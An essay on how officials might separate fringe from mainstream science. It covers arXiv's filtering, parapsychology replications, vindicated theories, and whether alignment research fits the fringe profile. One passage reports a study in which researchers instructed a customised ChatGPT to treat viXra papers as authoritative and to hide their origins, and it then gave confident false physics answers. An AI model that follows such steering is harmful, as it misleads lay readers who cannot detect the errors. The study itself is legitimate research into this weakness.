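The other test looked only at the most common words, such as "the" and "of". Ginsparg measured how often each one appeared, then used a statistical technique to reduce these frequencies to a few dimensions so that he could plot each paper as a point. Physics papers clustered in one area and computer-science papers in another, while some papers were far from both. He called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering", and concluded that people who train in a field and read its papers learn to write in a way that outsiders don't manage to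 imitate.

A paper that neither the software nor a moderator flagged went online automatically. For flagged papers, moderators used a test that Ginsparg had adapted from journal editors, asking whether a competent editor would send the paper to referees or reject it at once. They seldom had to read the paper to decide. They looked for familiar names, a standard topic, the usual methods and appropriate references. If in doubt, they had instructions to accept. One moderator thought he had rejected three to five papers in ten years. Across physics, moderators rejected just under one per cent of submissions in the year to June 2015.

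Moderators could also accept a paper but move it to another category. Sometimes this was a more suitable specialist category, which did the author no harm. The other option was General Physics, which Ginsparg set up in October 1996 for authors with conventional backgrounds whose work no longer interested any group of specialists. He took the idea from the American Physical Society, which let any member speak at its meetings and put the talks nobody wanted into a "general physics session". According to Collins and colleagues, about 30 papers a month went into General Physics, compared with about 3,500 in the specialist physics categories.

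arXiv's website did not say that General Physics was any different from the other categories, but physicists knew. Online, they described it as a trash bin and as a place for "laymen's fantasies". Clapham had more than 50 papers on arXiv, and the most recent 40 were all in General Physics, which helps explain why almost none of Collins's ten physicists had heard of him.

Collins and colleagues say that arXiv's criteria are essentially social because they indicate whether an author is "one of us". That is true of endorsement and affiliation. The software analyzes only the text, but much of what it detects is whether the author has spent time among physicists.

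### Complaints of wrongful exclusion

Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, accused arXiv of blacklisting scientists, and a website collected similar complaints from others. Ginsparg denied that arXiv targeted particular people, but admitted that its system immediately flagged papers on long outdated topics.

Reyes-Galindo's most detailed case is a physicist he calls Sisyphus, who began applying unusual mathematics to theoretical physics in the 1970s. Sisyphus held temporary posts at about a dozen highly ranked universities but never a permanent one. For years he had no trouble posting in arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics. Then he submitted a paper, written in a style he admits was glib, that he believed could solve one of the field's biggest mysteries. He later wrote a longer and more careful version, which arXiv rejected. He says arXiv told him that he had been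 writing papers of this sort for decades and that the referee saw no need to keep posting them.

arXiv offered to post the paper if a mainstream journal published it. Sisyphus had no academic support by then and gave up. The paper later appeared in a conference's proceedings, and he tried again. This time arXiv accepted it, but put it in General Physics. He guessed that a frustrated gatekeeper wanted to reduce its impact, but said he didn't know.

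This is Sisyphus's own account, and he may have left out weaknesses in his work. But the reason he reports concerns his history, not an error in the paper. Unlike members of the Natural Philosophy Alliance, he wasn't trying to overthrow physics. Another researcher had to get a paper into a high-profile journal before arXiv would post it in the same category. In disputed cases like these, arXiv, which hosts unreviewed papers, required more than a journal does.

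Style can also count against a competent author. Reyes-Galindo took a paper that moderators had moved to General Physics, written by someone at a well-regarded institution, and showed it to a scientist who knew the techniques it used. The scientist did not think the author was a crank. But he said that one diagram, which seemed to be a private way of picturing the mathematics, was the sort that makes physicists think "crackpot!"

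Reyes-Galindo mainly criticizes arXiv for treating interest to an existing community as if it were quality. A paper can be sound and still interest no established group of specialists, especially if it combines methods from several. The software could also reinforce its own suggestions, because moderators saw them before deciding and their decisions then helped to update the software. The moderators resisted the idea that the software shaped their choices, and Reyes-Galindo did not test whether it did.

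Such cases were uncommon. Even the outsiders whom Reyes-Galindo consulted, including Phil Gibbs, the founder of viXra, said arXiv served its purpose well most of the time. But the low rejection rate probably understates how many people arXiv kept out, since authors who couldn't find endorsers would not have reached a moderator.

arXiv also had to decide whose comments to display. In 2005 it introduced trackbacks, which let bloggers who discussed a paper put a link to their post on the paper's arXiv page. This happened during a bitter public argument over string theory, an attempt to unify physics that critics say makes no testable predictions. Ritson (2016), in *‘Crackpots’ and ‘active researchers’*, studied the dispute over which bloggers should have access. Physicists agreed almost unanimously that "crackpots" should not, but they could not agree on what a crackpot was, or on what made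 someone an "active researcher".

The best-known case was that of Peter Woit, a critic of string theory at Columbia University whose links arXiv refused. A post on Discover Magazine's website called this a serious mistake and said that nobody had given Woit an explicit reason. In a later blog post, *Some History of Science*, Woit reported that within a couple of years arXiv was showing links from sources that were obviously not active researchers, such as the technology news site Slashdot. He took this as proof that the rule about active researchers had never been the real reason for refusing his links. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Slashdot links are hard to explain if arXiv applied the rule consistently.

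The physicists Ritson studied were confident that crackpots existed and should be kept out, but they had no shared definition of a crackpot. An official who hopes to borrow their rule would therefore have trouble applying it.

### Could a language model make these judgements?

An official might now ask a chatbot instead. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of written text to predict what comes next. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that these models lack what they need to identify fringe science. Physicists learn to make the judgements in the table mainly by talking in small groups of specialists, and models have no access to those conversations. The problem is worst with new ideas, because at first hardly anyone has written about them, so a model has little text to help it distinguish a promising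 idea from a fringe one.

Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar judgements from text alone, for example by learning that physicists rarely cite viXra. But they doubt that physicists would be comfortable with this as a substitute, since a model that relied on what is common in the literature would rule out every radical idea from the start.

arXiv's software is some evidence that text can take a machine further than they suggest. It never heard a physicist speak, yet Ginsparg thought it could spot papers that belonged nowhere better than some moderators could. What physicists learn through conversation evidently leaves traces in their writing. But the software only identified unusual papers, and people still decided what to do with them. It learned partly from those people's decisions, too.

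Collins and Thorne's main experiment used a puzzle rather than a fringe paper. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes. One holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one in three to two in three. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. They gave this version to 20 models in late April 2025, and all 20 advised the contestant to switch. They also asked people, and used ten of the 14 replies. All ten people considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

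The contrast is striking, but it only weakly supports a claim about physics. People who get an odd question from a researcher may look for a catch. The models are also well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it online, and they would attribute that success to the new text rather than to better reasoning. A model that later gives the right answer therefore can't count against them. To test their theory, someone would have to keep inventing puzzles and give them to models before anyone published the answers.

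A second paper, *Large language models eroding science understanding* by Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), deals with fringe science directly. They wanted to show how easily someone could make a chatbot present fringe physics as fact. Two of the five authors, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, are physics professors at Cardiff. They selected ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137 and describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant but have no theory that predicts it.

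Their colleagues uploaded each set of papers to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They did not retrain the model, but instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Selecting the papers took about ten hours for each topic, and the rest took a few hours more.

The physicists then put five questions about the fine-structure constant and six about gravitational waves to the customised versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and gave each answer two separate marks for correctness, each out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT's marks ranged from 6 to 10, while the customised version never got more than 2. Its answer to whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves was that the signals were real but were not ripples in spacetime. The gap was similar for the fine-structure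 constant. According to the customised version, the constant could be derived from the best way of packing spheres, an idea with no accepted basis in physics.

This shows that someone with no special access can build a fluent and misleading physics adviser in a couple of days. It doesn't show that a model can't recognise fringe science, because Collins and colleagues had told this one to trust the viXra papers. Ordinary ChatGPT, without those instructions, mostly gave the mainstream answer. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions, although the gap is too large for that to matter much. A bigger limitation is that no members of the public took part. Collins and colleagues say lay readers would not notice anything wrong, citing the non-physicists among them, who couldn't tell either.

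They also gave ordinary models a harder test, closer to the judgement Collins's ten physicists made. They asked a group of models to write up a supposed LIGO discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed this. None noticed that LIGO could not detect a system with such a heavy black hole. Some might have done better if asked directly whether the claim was credible, since their task was to write a paper, not to assess the claim. An official who consults a chatbot about a new claim should at least ask whether it is credible, not just ask for an explanation.

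## Can the criteria tell bad science from new science?

Collins and colleagues leave it to scientists to decide whether a fringe group is right. An official who uses their criteria still needs to know how often such groups turn out to be right, because she loses something each time she ignores one that is. She can get some idea by looking at theories that scientists once rejected and later accepted, and asking how she would have classified them while they were still rejected.

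### Theories that recovered

Gradowski (2024) collects cases of this kind in *Fringe Theories*. The best known is continental drift. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed in the early 1910s that the continents move. Geologists ridiculed the idea, and between 1930 and 1960 hardly anyone published on it. Geologists accepted it around 1967, after finding good evidence that the sea floor spreads.

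An official in 1950 would have found little wrong with the supporters of continental drift. They addressed other geologists, offered the usual kinds of evidence, and cared more about explaining the Earth's surface than attacking anyone. She might have hesitated over revolutionary intent, because geologists thought drift contradicted their principle that slow, familiar processes had shaped the Earth. But Wegener wasn't trying to change what counts as evidence. The only characteristic that clearly applied was the sell-by date, since geologists had argued about drift in the 1920s and then dropped the argument. Collins and colleagues give parapsychology the same profile.

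Research on whether birds have a magnetic sense once resembled parapsychology even more closely. In 1859 a naturalist suggested that migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Twenty years later the biologist August Weismann dismissed the idea in *Nature* as "absurd". By the early 1960s several experimenters had looked for the effect and failed to find it. Nobody knew of a mechanism, and the field seemed too weak for an animal to detect. Then Wolfgang Wiltschko, a doctoral student, and his professor put robins inside coils that shifted magnetic north, and the birds changed direction to match. They published this result in 1966, and biologists now accept that birds have a magnetic sense.

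An official in 1960 would therefore have seen a century-old claim with no mechanism and a record of failed experiments, just as she would have in parapsychology. A physicist could have told her that magnetic fields exist while psi would need something new, but the criteria don't cover this difference. Gradowski concludes that a long stay on the fringe doesn't prove a theory will remain there. Collins and colleagues never said it did, but an official who acts on the sell-by date may end up treating the theory as if it were false.

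Collins and colleagues correctly class quantum foundations as mainstream, but they did so in 2017, when the subject was respectable again. An official applying the criteria in 1960 could reasonably have judged it past its sell-by date, because most physicists had treated the matter as closed after Einstein and Niels Bohr argued about the meaning of quantum theory in the 1920s and 1930s.

She would have objected more to the Fundamental Fysiks Group, with its interest in telepathy. Yet one of its members, Nick Herbert, made a useful mistake. He designed a device that was supposed to send signals faster than light by copying particles of light. Some mainstream physicists read his work anyway, and in looking for the flaw they proved in 1982 that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Quantum cryptography relies on this result, because it means that an eavesdropper can't copy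 a message unnoticed. This is one of the main episodes in Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics*.

Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, lost favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that the simplest kind had severe limits. Interest returned in the 1980s, then faded until a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. The researchers who persisted published in ordinary journals and wanted to add to computer science, so an official could at worst have called their work outdated.

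In these cases the criteria that concern a group's aims do fairly well, and the sell-by date does badly. The criteria also improve on some other tests by ignoring credentials. Gradowski found that nearly all the vindicated theories she studied came from outsiders to the field. Wegener had read geology for only a few months before he announced his theory, so he might have failed Weinel's test of expertise and would have struggled to find endorsers on a server like arXiv.

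Gradowski selected her cases because the theories succeeded, so they can't show how often rejected theories succeed. She grants that most seem to fail. Some of the delays would have happened even without ridicule. Specialists dismissed the Golgi body, a structure inside cells, as a product of bad staining for over half a century, until the electron microscope settled the matter. Geologists likewise needed surveys of the ocean floor that nobody could have made in Wegener's time.

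### Bem's precognition experiments

Parapsychology got another hearing in 2011, when the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal, published *Feeling the Future* by Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Bem took standard psychological effects and reversed the order of events, so that people responded before the event that was supposed to influence them.

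In the first experiment, 100 students each made 36 guesses about which of two curtains on a computer screen had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, students guessed correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. With other pictures they scored 49.8 per cent. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Across all nine, the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider small but worth reporting.

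Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the experiments. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. One of the failures combined three attempts at Bem's ninth experiment, with 150 participants. Bem and other researchers replied with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, also called *Feeling the future* (2015). It covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and supported his claim. But if researchers tend to publish successes but not failures, pooling the published studies repeats that bias.

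Collins had argued that a failed replication settles little, because the two sides disagree about what a competent experiment is. The Transparent Psi Project tried to avoid this problem by having both sides agree on the experiment beforehand. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it revised a plan for repeating his first experiment until they agreed it was sound. They also decided in advance what each possible result would mean.

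Ten laboratories took part. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before they could begin. The software ran on a central server and sent data as they came in to a public archive, where anyone could see later changes. Outside auditors checked the project. The researchers would declare a result only if four statistical tests all agreed. The 2,115 participants completed 37,836 trials with erotic pictures and had a success rate of 49.89 per cent, and all four tests favoured chance.

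*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) then reported three online studies that used the same procedures with 26,483 participants. The table compares the results for erotic pictures.

| Study | Trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem, first experiment | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
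| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

Participants in Study 2 did worse than chance by a margin that luck alone would produce only about once in 75 studies. Walleczek and colleagues point out that a believer could say people were using precognition to avoid the pictures. Study 3 was larger and found no effect, so a fluke is the more likely explanation.

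Some parapsychologists hold that an experimenter's own psychic powers can spoil a result, so believers could also object that most of the scientists who led the laboratories in the 2023 study had little belief in the paranormal. This objection is less convincing because half the people who approved the study's plan were on the believers' side. The study's designers calculated that it would very probably detect a true success rate of 51 per cent, but would usually miss one of 50.2 per cent. Its result is therefore strong evidence against the effect Bem reported, but weaker evidence against a much smaller one.

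All this supports treating the scientific controversy over parapsychology as over, although an official who counted papers in psychology journals after 2011 would have seen an apparently lively controversy about precognition. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* quotes one assessment that Bem persuaded very few scientists, but made them distrust their own experiments because he had used the same methods as many social psychologists.

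Those methods left researchers a lot of freedom. If someone makes ten independent comparisons where there is no real effect, and counts as a success any result that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists Bem's paper among the events that led psychologists to reform their field. One of the reforms was the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone collects the data. According to Kekecs and colleagues, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was using an early form of it in the 1970s, before psychologists took it up.

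The sell-by date was therefore a good guide to whether precognition was still an open question, but psychologists would have learned less if they had all followed it and ignored Bem's work.

### Can an official observe what a group is aiming for?

Bem's case also raises a problem for the criteria that concern aims. He wrote in 2011 that his main goal was to demonstrate psi in experiments that independent researchers could replicate. In 2017 he told a journalist, in an interview quoted by Replication Index (2018), a blog critical of his work, that his past experiments had always been "rhetorical devices" and that he had never really worried about whether they would replicate. An official assessing his aims in 2011 would have relied on the first statement. A group that knows its funding depends on having the right aims will also learn to say it has them.

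Collins and colleagues can reply that they assess institutions, whose aims are easier to see than one person's motives. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, for example, openly rejected scientific authority. Conduct is also harder to fake than a mission statement. Whatever Bem privately thought about replication, he gave his materials to anyone who wanted to repeat his experiments, including people who expected to prove him wrong. An official should give this more weight than either of his statements. She can't rely much on conduct when judging a new group, which has had little time to show how it behaves.

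### Does exclusion create the fringe?

A group may also be hostile and isolated because scientists shut it out. An official who then classified it as oppositional would be faulting it for having been excluded. Gradowski similarly argues that if scientists refuse to work on a theory, its lack of progress is unsurprising and can't later justify their refusal. She gives the example of Robin Baker, a zoologist who studied whether humans have a magnetic sense and eventually left academia because of the ridicule.

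The best reply is that exclusion doesn't affect every group this way. Universities and journals have kept parapsychologists out for generations without turning them against science, so something other than exclusion must explain why the Alliance turned out so differently. An official can also look at the order of events, because a group's hostility is weaker evidence about its original aims if it tried for years to persuade specialists before turning against them.

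This works for opposition and individualism. It doesn't work for the sell-by date, which describes how other scientists treat the group. An official who cuts a group's funding because scientists ignore it makes it easier for them to keep ignoring it.

### Which scientists are the mainstream?

The criteria also assume that an official knows who the mainstream is. In a 1979 survey that Bem cites, 34 per cent of psychologists at American colleges said psi was impossible, but only 2 per cent of professors in other subjects did. An official who asked only psychologists would find the question much more settled than one who asked the whole faculty.

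A young field may have no settled view. In 2023, dozens of researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, pseudoscience. Respected scientists were on both sides. The signatories worried that the theory implies that some inactive electronic circuits are conscious, and that it might influence the treatment of coma patients. An official couldn't have used the mainstream view to judge this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what that view was.

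Collins and colleagues can say that they built the criteria for clearer cases, and some of the characteristics don't depend on a consensus. But an official can't say the argument over a claim has ended until she knows whose argument counts. If specialists are split, she should report that there is no consensus to start from, rather than pick one side and call the other fringe.

### Bad science with good manners

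Some poor research has none of the six fringe characteristics. Bem was a respected professor writing for other psychologists, and his experiments passed peer review. Apart from their subject, they resembled many other studies in social psychology, a good number of which have also failed to replicate. Gradowski describes a more harmful case, in which the sugar industry paid Harvard researchers for a review that blamed heart disease on saturated fat. She says the review held back research on sugar for nearly half a century. It should count as norm-violating, but nobody could have classified it that way while the payment was secret.

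Collins and colleagues would answer that they are trying to identify who belongs to the scientific conversation, and that the people in it are often wrong. Scientists have other ways of catching bad work, such as replication. This division of labour is reasonable as long as officials understand it, because an official who took a mainstream classification as a sign of quality would have trusted the sugar review.

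### Judging the evidence instead

Many philosophers would rather judge the reliability of the claims. Sven Ove Hansson calls a claim pseudoscientific if it concerns a question within the reach of science, is too unreliable to trust, and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge available. Maarten Boudry argues that separating sound inquiry from bogus inquiry matters much more than separating science from, say, history.

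When Boudry and his fellow philosopher Massimo Pigliucci edited a collection on pseudoscience in 2013, they deliberately left out sociology inspired by social constructivism and postmodernism, which they called "a type of pseudodiscipline in its own right". Collins and colleagues remarked that, as a result, the book's section on sociology contained little serious sociology.

The great advantage of a reliability test is that it can catch bad science that follows the social norms of science. It also wouldn't have rejected Wiltschko's robin experiment, which worked whatever biologists thought of the idea. But someone has to judge reliability, and in 2011 an official would have needed to know a good deal of statistics to see what was wrong with Bem's paper, which the journal's own reviewers had let through. If she asked experts to judge for her, she would again have to decide which experts to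 ask. Popper's test is easier to apply, but it wouldn't have ruled out Bem's paper, because his hypothesis was plainly falsifiable.

Resnik and Elliott (2023), in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, take a position between the two approaches. They think science is too varied for a strict definition, and would judge research by how far it meets a list of norms. Like Collins and colleagues, they treat science as a family resemblance. But they apply their norms to particular studies as well as whole fields, and they allow for degrees, as a restaurant inspector does in giving an A or a B for hygiene. A judge or a drug regulator usually needs to know whether a study is good enough for a particular decision, which she can't learn from a label for the whole field.

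An official can check some of these norms without understanding the research. For the Transparent Psi Project, she could have seen that the researchers published their plan in advance, made their data public and got their opponents to approve the method. She would have learned more about precognition from this than from the eight characteristics. However, data collection took more than two years, and 27 of the 37 laboratories that signed up never completed enrolment. Researchers also can't run a trial like this for every theory, and nobody could have arranged one for continental drift in 1930.

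Gradowski is less interested in sorting theories than in changing how scientists treat the rejected ones. She wants scientists to be more tolerant, which at a minimum means not interfering with research on theories they don't believe. She answers worries about cost by noting that most fringe researchers pay for their own work. That is a good reason to leave them alone, but she would also like trained scientists to collaborate with them and look for the most charitable version of each theory, which would take a lot of the scientists' time.

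She accepts that tolerance can do harm, and mentions the lives lost in South Africa while Mbeki entertained unorthodox theories of AIDS, but she distinguishes tolerating a theory from believing it. On policy, this puts her closer to Collins than she first appears, since he also thinks that a government can start from the consensus while researchers carry on with ideas that most scientists have dropped. Similarly, *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* notes that the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it neither irrational nor unscientific to work on a stagnating research programme in the hope of reviving it. Whether anyone should pay for the work is a harder question.

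### What do the mistakes cost?

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 unorthodox research programmes are right, and an official uses the criteria to decide which ones to ignore. Suppose she flags 90 per cent of the wrong programmes, but also 30 per cent of the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and ignored | 6 | 882 | 888 | 0.7% |
| Left for consideration | 14 | 98 | 112 | 12.5% |
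| All programmes | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

Applying the criteria raises the share of right programmes among those she considers from 2 per cent to 12.5 per cent, but it also excludes six that were right. Most of the remaining programmes are still wrong, so passing the criteria is not enough reason to believe one.

If she can examine only 112 programmes, she should use the criteria. They give her 14 right ones, while choosing 112 at random would give her two on average. Missing the other six is a weak objection, because a random choice would miss about 18.

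These results depend heavily on the error rates, which nobody has measured. The historical cases suggest that 30 per cent could be far too low if she ignores programmes past their sell-by date, since that criterion applied to continental drift and arguably to every other theory that recovered. If she flagged 90 per cent of both the right and the wrong programmes, she would be left with two right and 98 wrong, the same 2 per cent she would get by choosing at random. She could drop the sell-by date and rely on the criteria about aims, but then parapsychology would pass.

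Now suppose she could afford to examine all 1,000 programmes, at £100,000 each. Ignoring the 888 she flagged would save £88.8 million but lose six programmes that were right. She would gain overall only if those six were worth less than £14.8 million each on average.

Some vindicated theories were probably worth less than that. For centuries sailors reported seas that glowed from horizon to horizon, and scientists dismissed the reports as hallucinations until satellite images confirmed one in 2005. The delay did little harm. Other theories were worth far more. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in a Vienna maternity hospital, found that fewer women died of childbed fever if doctors disinfected their hands. Most doctors rejected his explanation, and women went on dying of the infection for decades. If one of the six is like his, the £88.8 million was not worth saving, even if the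 other five were worth nothing.

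## Do the aims of alignment research fit the profile of fringe science?

Collins and colleagues don't mention alignment research, and nobody appears to have applied their criteria to it in print. The classification below is therefore a first attempt. It has a weaker basis than theirs because it rests on the writings of alignment researchers and their critics rather than on fieldwork.

Alignment research includes activities with different aims, so a single verdict on all of it would mislead an official. It has four main strands:

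- Theory is the mathematical and conceptual work that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and on online forums such as LessWrong.
- Experiments test how trained models behave and whether researchers can correct them.
- Catastrophe arguments concern how AI might kill or disempower humanity, and include forecasts of how likely this is and when it might happen. The best-known early statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
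- Campaigning uses books, films, open letters and protests to persuade the public and governments to act.

Yudkowsky has worked on theory, catastrophe arguments and campaigning. This doesn't prevent classification, because Collins and colleagues classify activities and institutions, not people. In the table, "disputed" means there is serious evidence on both sides.

| Strand | Past sell-by date | Pathological individualism | Primarily oppositional | Revolutionary intent | Norm-violating | Oblique orientation | Main evidence |
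|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, about 2015 | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | No | Self-published essays; reasoning about machines nobody had built |
| Theory, 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | No | Loss of support within the field; calls to replace mainstream concepts |
| Experiments, about 2015 | No | No | No | No | No | No | A research agenda in ordinary machine-learning terms |
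| Experiments, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Disputed | No | Publication in leading journals; company vetting; charges of bias |
| Catastrophe arguments, about 2015 | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Failed predictions of earlier decades; a book that reached the public |
| Catastrophe arguments, 2026 | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Live disagreement among experts; charges of ideology and of serving companies |
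| Campaigning, about 2015 | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed | An open letter addressed mainly to researchers |
| Campaigning, 2026 | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | A popular book and a film; demands to halt development |

The aims of alignment research clearly fit only one mark of fringe science. This is surprising, because David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes him and the researcher Naomi Saphra, who compares the academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Alignment research in 2015 was therefore on the fringe in the basic sense that the mainstream ignored it. The marks show how far its aims explain this.

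### The sell-by date

The "sell-by date" criterion did not fit alignment theory in 2015, because machine-learning researchers had never argued about the theory enough to tire of it. The criterion is more plausible for the catastrophe arguments. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Early AI researchers also made bold predictions about their field, which failed. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI. Most researchers turned to narrower problems, and some came to see talk of superhuman machines as hype that could cost them their funding again.

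Decades before 2015, researchers had stopped expecting such machines soon. They had hardly discussed whether the machines would be dangerous, so it would have been wrong to say in 2015 that the field had already dropped the subject.

As of 2026, the criterion no longer fits the catastrophe arguments. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, set out to explain why experts disagree so strongly about whether superhuman AI threatens humanity, and that disagreement is a sign of a live dispute. Safety research is also popular with students. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years.

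Theoretical work, by contrast, has lost support within the field. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the organisations with most of the field's money and jobs are strongly sceptical of "agent foundations", the study of idealised rational agents that MIRI led. MIRI no longer has a team for it, though the former members continue the work. Like parapsychologists, they can point out that nobody has refuted them. Whether this mark of fringe science applies is disputed, because the people who lost interest were mostly other alignment researchers, and the wider machine learning field had never debated the subject.

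### Whose judgement do theorists accept?

Collins and colleagues call individual blogs pathologically individualistic because work appears on them before anyone has assessed it, and alignment theorists have published much of their work this way on LessWrong. But machine-learning researchers now routinely post papers online before peer review, so this standard, taken literally, would classify mainstream machine learning as fringe too. A more useful test is whether alignment theorists accept anyone else's judgement of their work.

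Some evidence suggests that the aims of alignment research fit the profile of fringe science. To publish on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, an author has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The Natural Philosophy Alliance would not have accepted such a rule.

There is also evidence that alignment research does not fit the profile. In early 2022, someone with a background in AI research asked on LessWrong whether alignment was a pseudoscience. One commenter replied that the forum's participants weren't unified enough for that. People in a scientific or even a pseudoscientific field, the commenter argued, agree to some extent on the basic questions and on which of them are closed, whereas many people on LessWrong made a point of distrusting every method, including their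 own. The commenter thought the forum most resembled philosophy, where people can gain status by claiming to know less than everyone else.

Ngo's essay suggests that this attitude persists. He says that nearly all the people who produce important new concepts work apart from the field's main organisations, and he thinks one researcher he admires would think better if he moved further away from them. One such concept is that a language model's behaviour depends on which persona it adopts. A commenter called the work on personas "unfalsifiable just so stories". The forums differ from the Alliance in having exchanges like this one, since the Alliance's members mostly came to present their own theories. This mark remains disputed because such exchanges don't show that criticism can settle a matter.

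Nothing similar applies to the other strands. Experimenters work in teams and reuse each other's methods, people who argue about catastrophe answer each other's published arguments, and campaigners can't achieve much alone.

### Two ways of describing an AI system

Ngo mainly discusses why alignment researchers and other machine learning researchers found it so hard to talk to each other. He blames a difference in ontology, the set of concepts people use to describe a subject.

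In what he calls the ML ontology, you give a system a goal by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour during training. Telling the system in English what to do made no sense in these terms. Researchers using the alignment ontology distinguished outer alignment, which means that the reward function captures what the designers want, from inner alignment, which means that the trained system pursues the goal the reward function specifies. They also discussed situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of whether it is being trained, tested or used.

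Ngo thinks the alignment ontology has been winning because it describes large language models better. People now give these models instructions in English, and mainstream researchers have started to talk about situational awareness. He thinks these researchers have fitted both ideas into their existing framework without noticing the confusion this causes, and that most of them couldn't explain clearly why a model follows instructions.

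Ngo took part in the dispute he is judging, and his own footnote complicates his conclusion, because training models to follow instructions also introduced the concept of a persona, which he says fits neither ontology. Still, his account gives an official a way to tell whether alignment theory is primarily oppositional. A society that exists to attack relativity would have nothing left to do if physicists gave up the theory, but alignment theorists would still have to work out how to make AI systems safe if every machine-learning researcher adopted the alignment ontology. Ngo also credits mainstream researchers with pushing his colleagues to be more precise and to use the existing literature, while the Alliance would not give physicists similar credit.

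The catastrophe arguments are even less oppositional, because people who expect machine learning to soon produce superhuman systems have more confidence in its methods than many researchers who use them.

Campaigning is harder to assess. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the movement for a pause opposes the field's main project. But Collins and colleagues had in mind groups that oppose a field's findings, and people can oppose a project without doing that. A physicist who campaigns against nuclear weapons, for example, still accepts that they work. Whether the pause movement fits the profile is disputed because its campaigners also reject many researchers' judgement that the risk is small or manageable.

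### Is it a revolution?

Collins and colleagues want scientific revolutionaries to be reluctant, but Ngo is not reluctant. He says progress comes from developing a different ontology until it can replace the old one, and that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to mainstream concepts. He would rather they had protected their ideas from machine-learning researchers until the ideas were stronger.

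Ngo regrets several attempts to translate alignment into machine-learning terms, including a paper of his own. He also criticises OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model supervised a larger one to stand in for people supervising systems cleverer than themselves. He thinks the project never moved beyond the concepts of machine learning and was unpromising from the start. A commenter replied that the researchers had deliberately put alignment in those terms so that machine-learning researchers could contribute.

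The translators behaved as scientists should by Collins's standard, and Ngo considers this their mistake. But an official can't take his view as the field's, because by his own account a major funder and various other groups pushed hard for engagement with the ML ontology, and he did too for some years.

Even Ngo may not have revolutionary intent in the sense Collins and colleagues mean. They distinguish revolutions in theory, like those Kuhn described, from revolutions in the institution of science, and most of their examples of revolutionary intent are institutional. Ngo wants new concepts and judges them by how well they describe real AI systems, as any scientist might. The concepts he would replace are also young and far less established than the second law of thermodynamics.

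### Arguing without the evidence

The stronger argument that alignment research has revolutionary intent is that some of its defenders seem to propose changing what counts as evidence. Collins and colleagues object to creationists for making such a change.

The person who asked on LessWrong about pseudoscience had come to feel that the field was an exercise in building fictional worlds. In this person's view, its basic concepts had no definitions, and its questions relied on unrealistic assumptions about how AI systems might work. The person also thought that people in the field described complex problems in vague mathematical terms, solved them with equally vague operations, and reached the conclusions they preferred.

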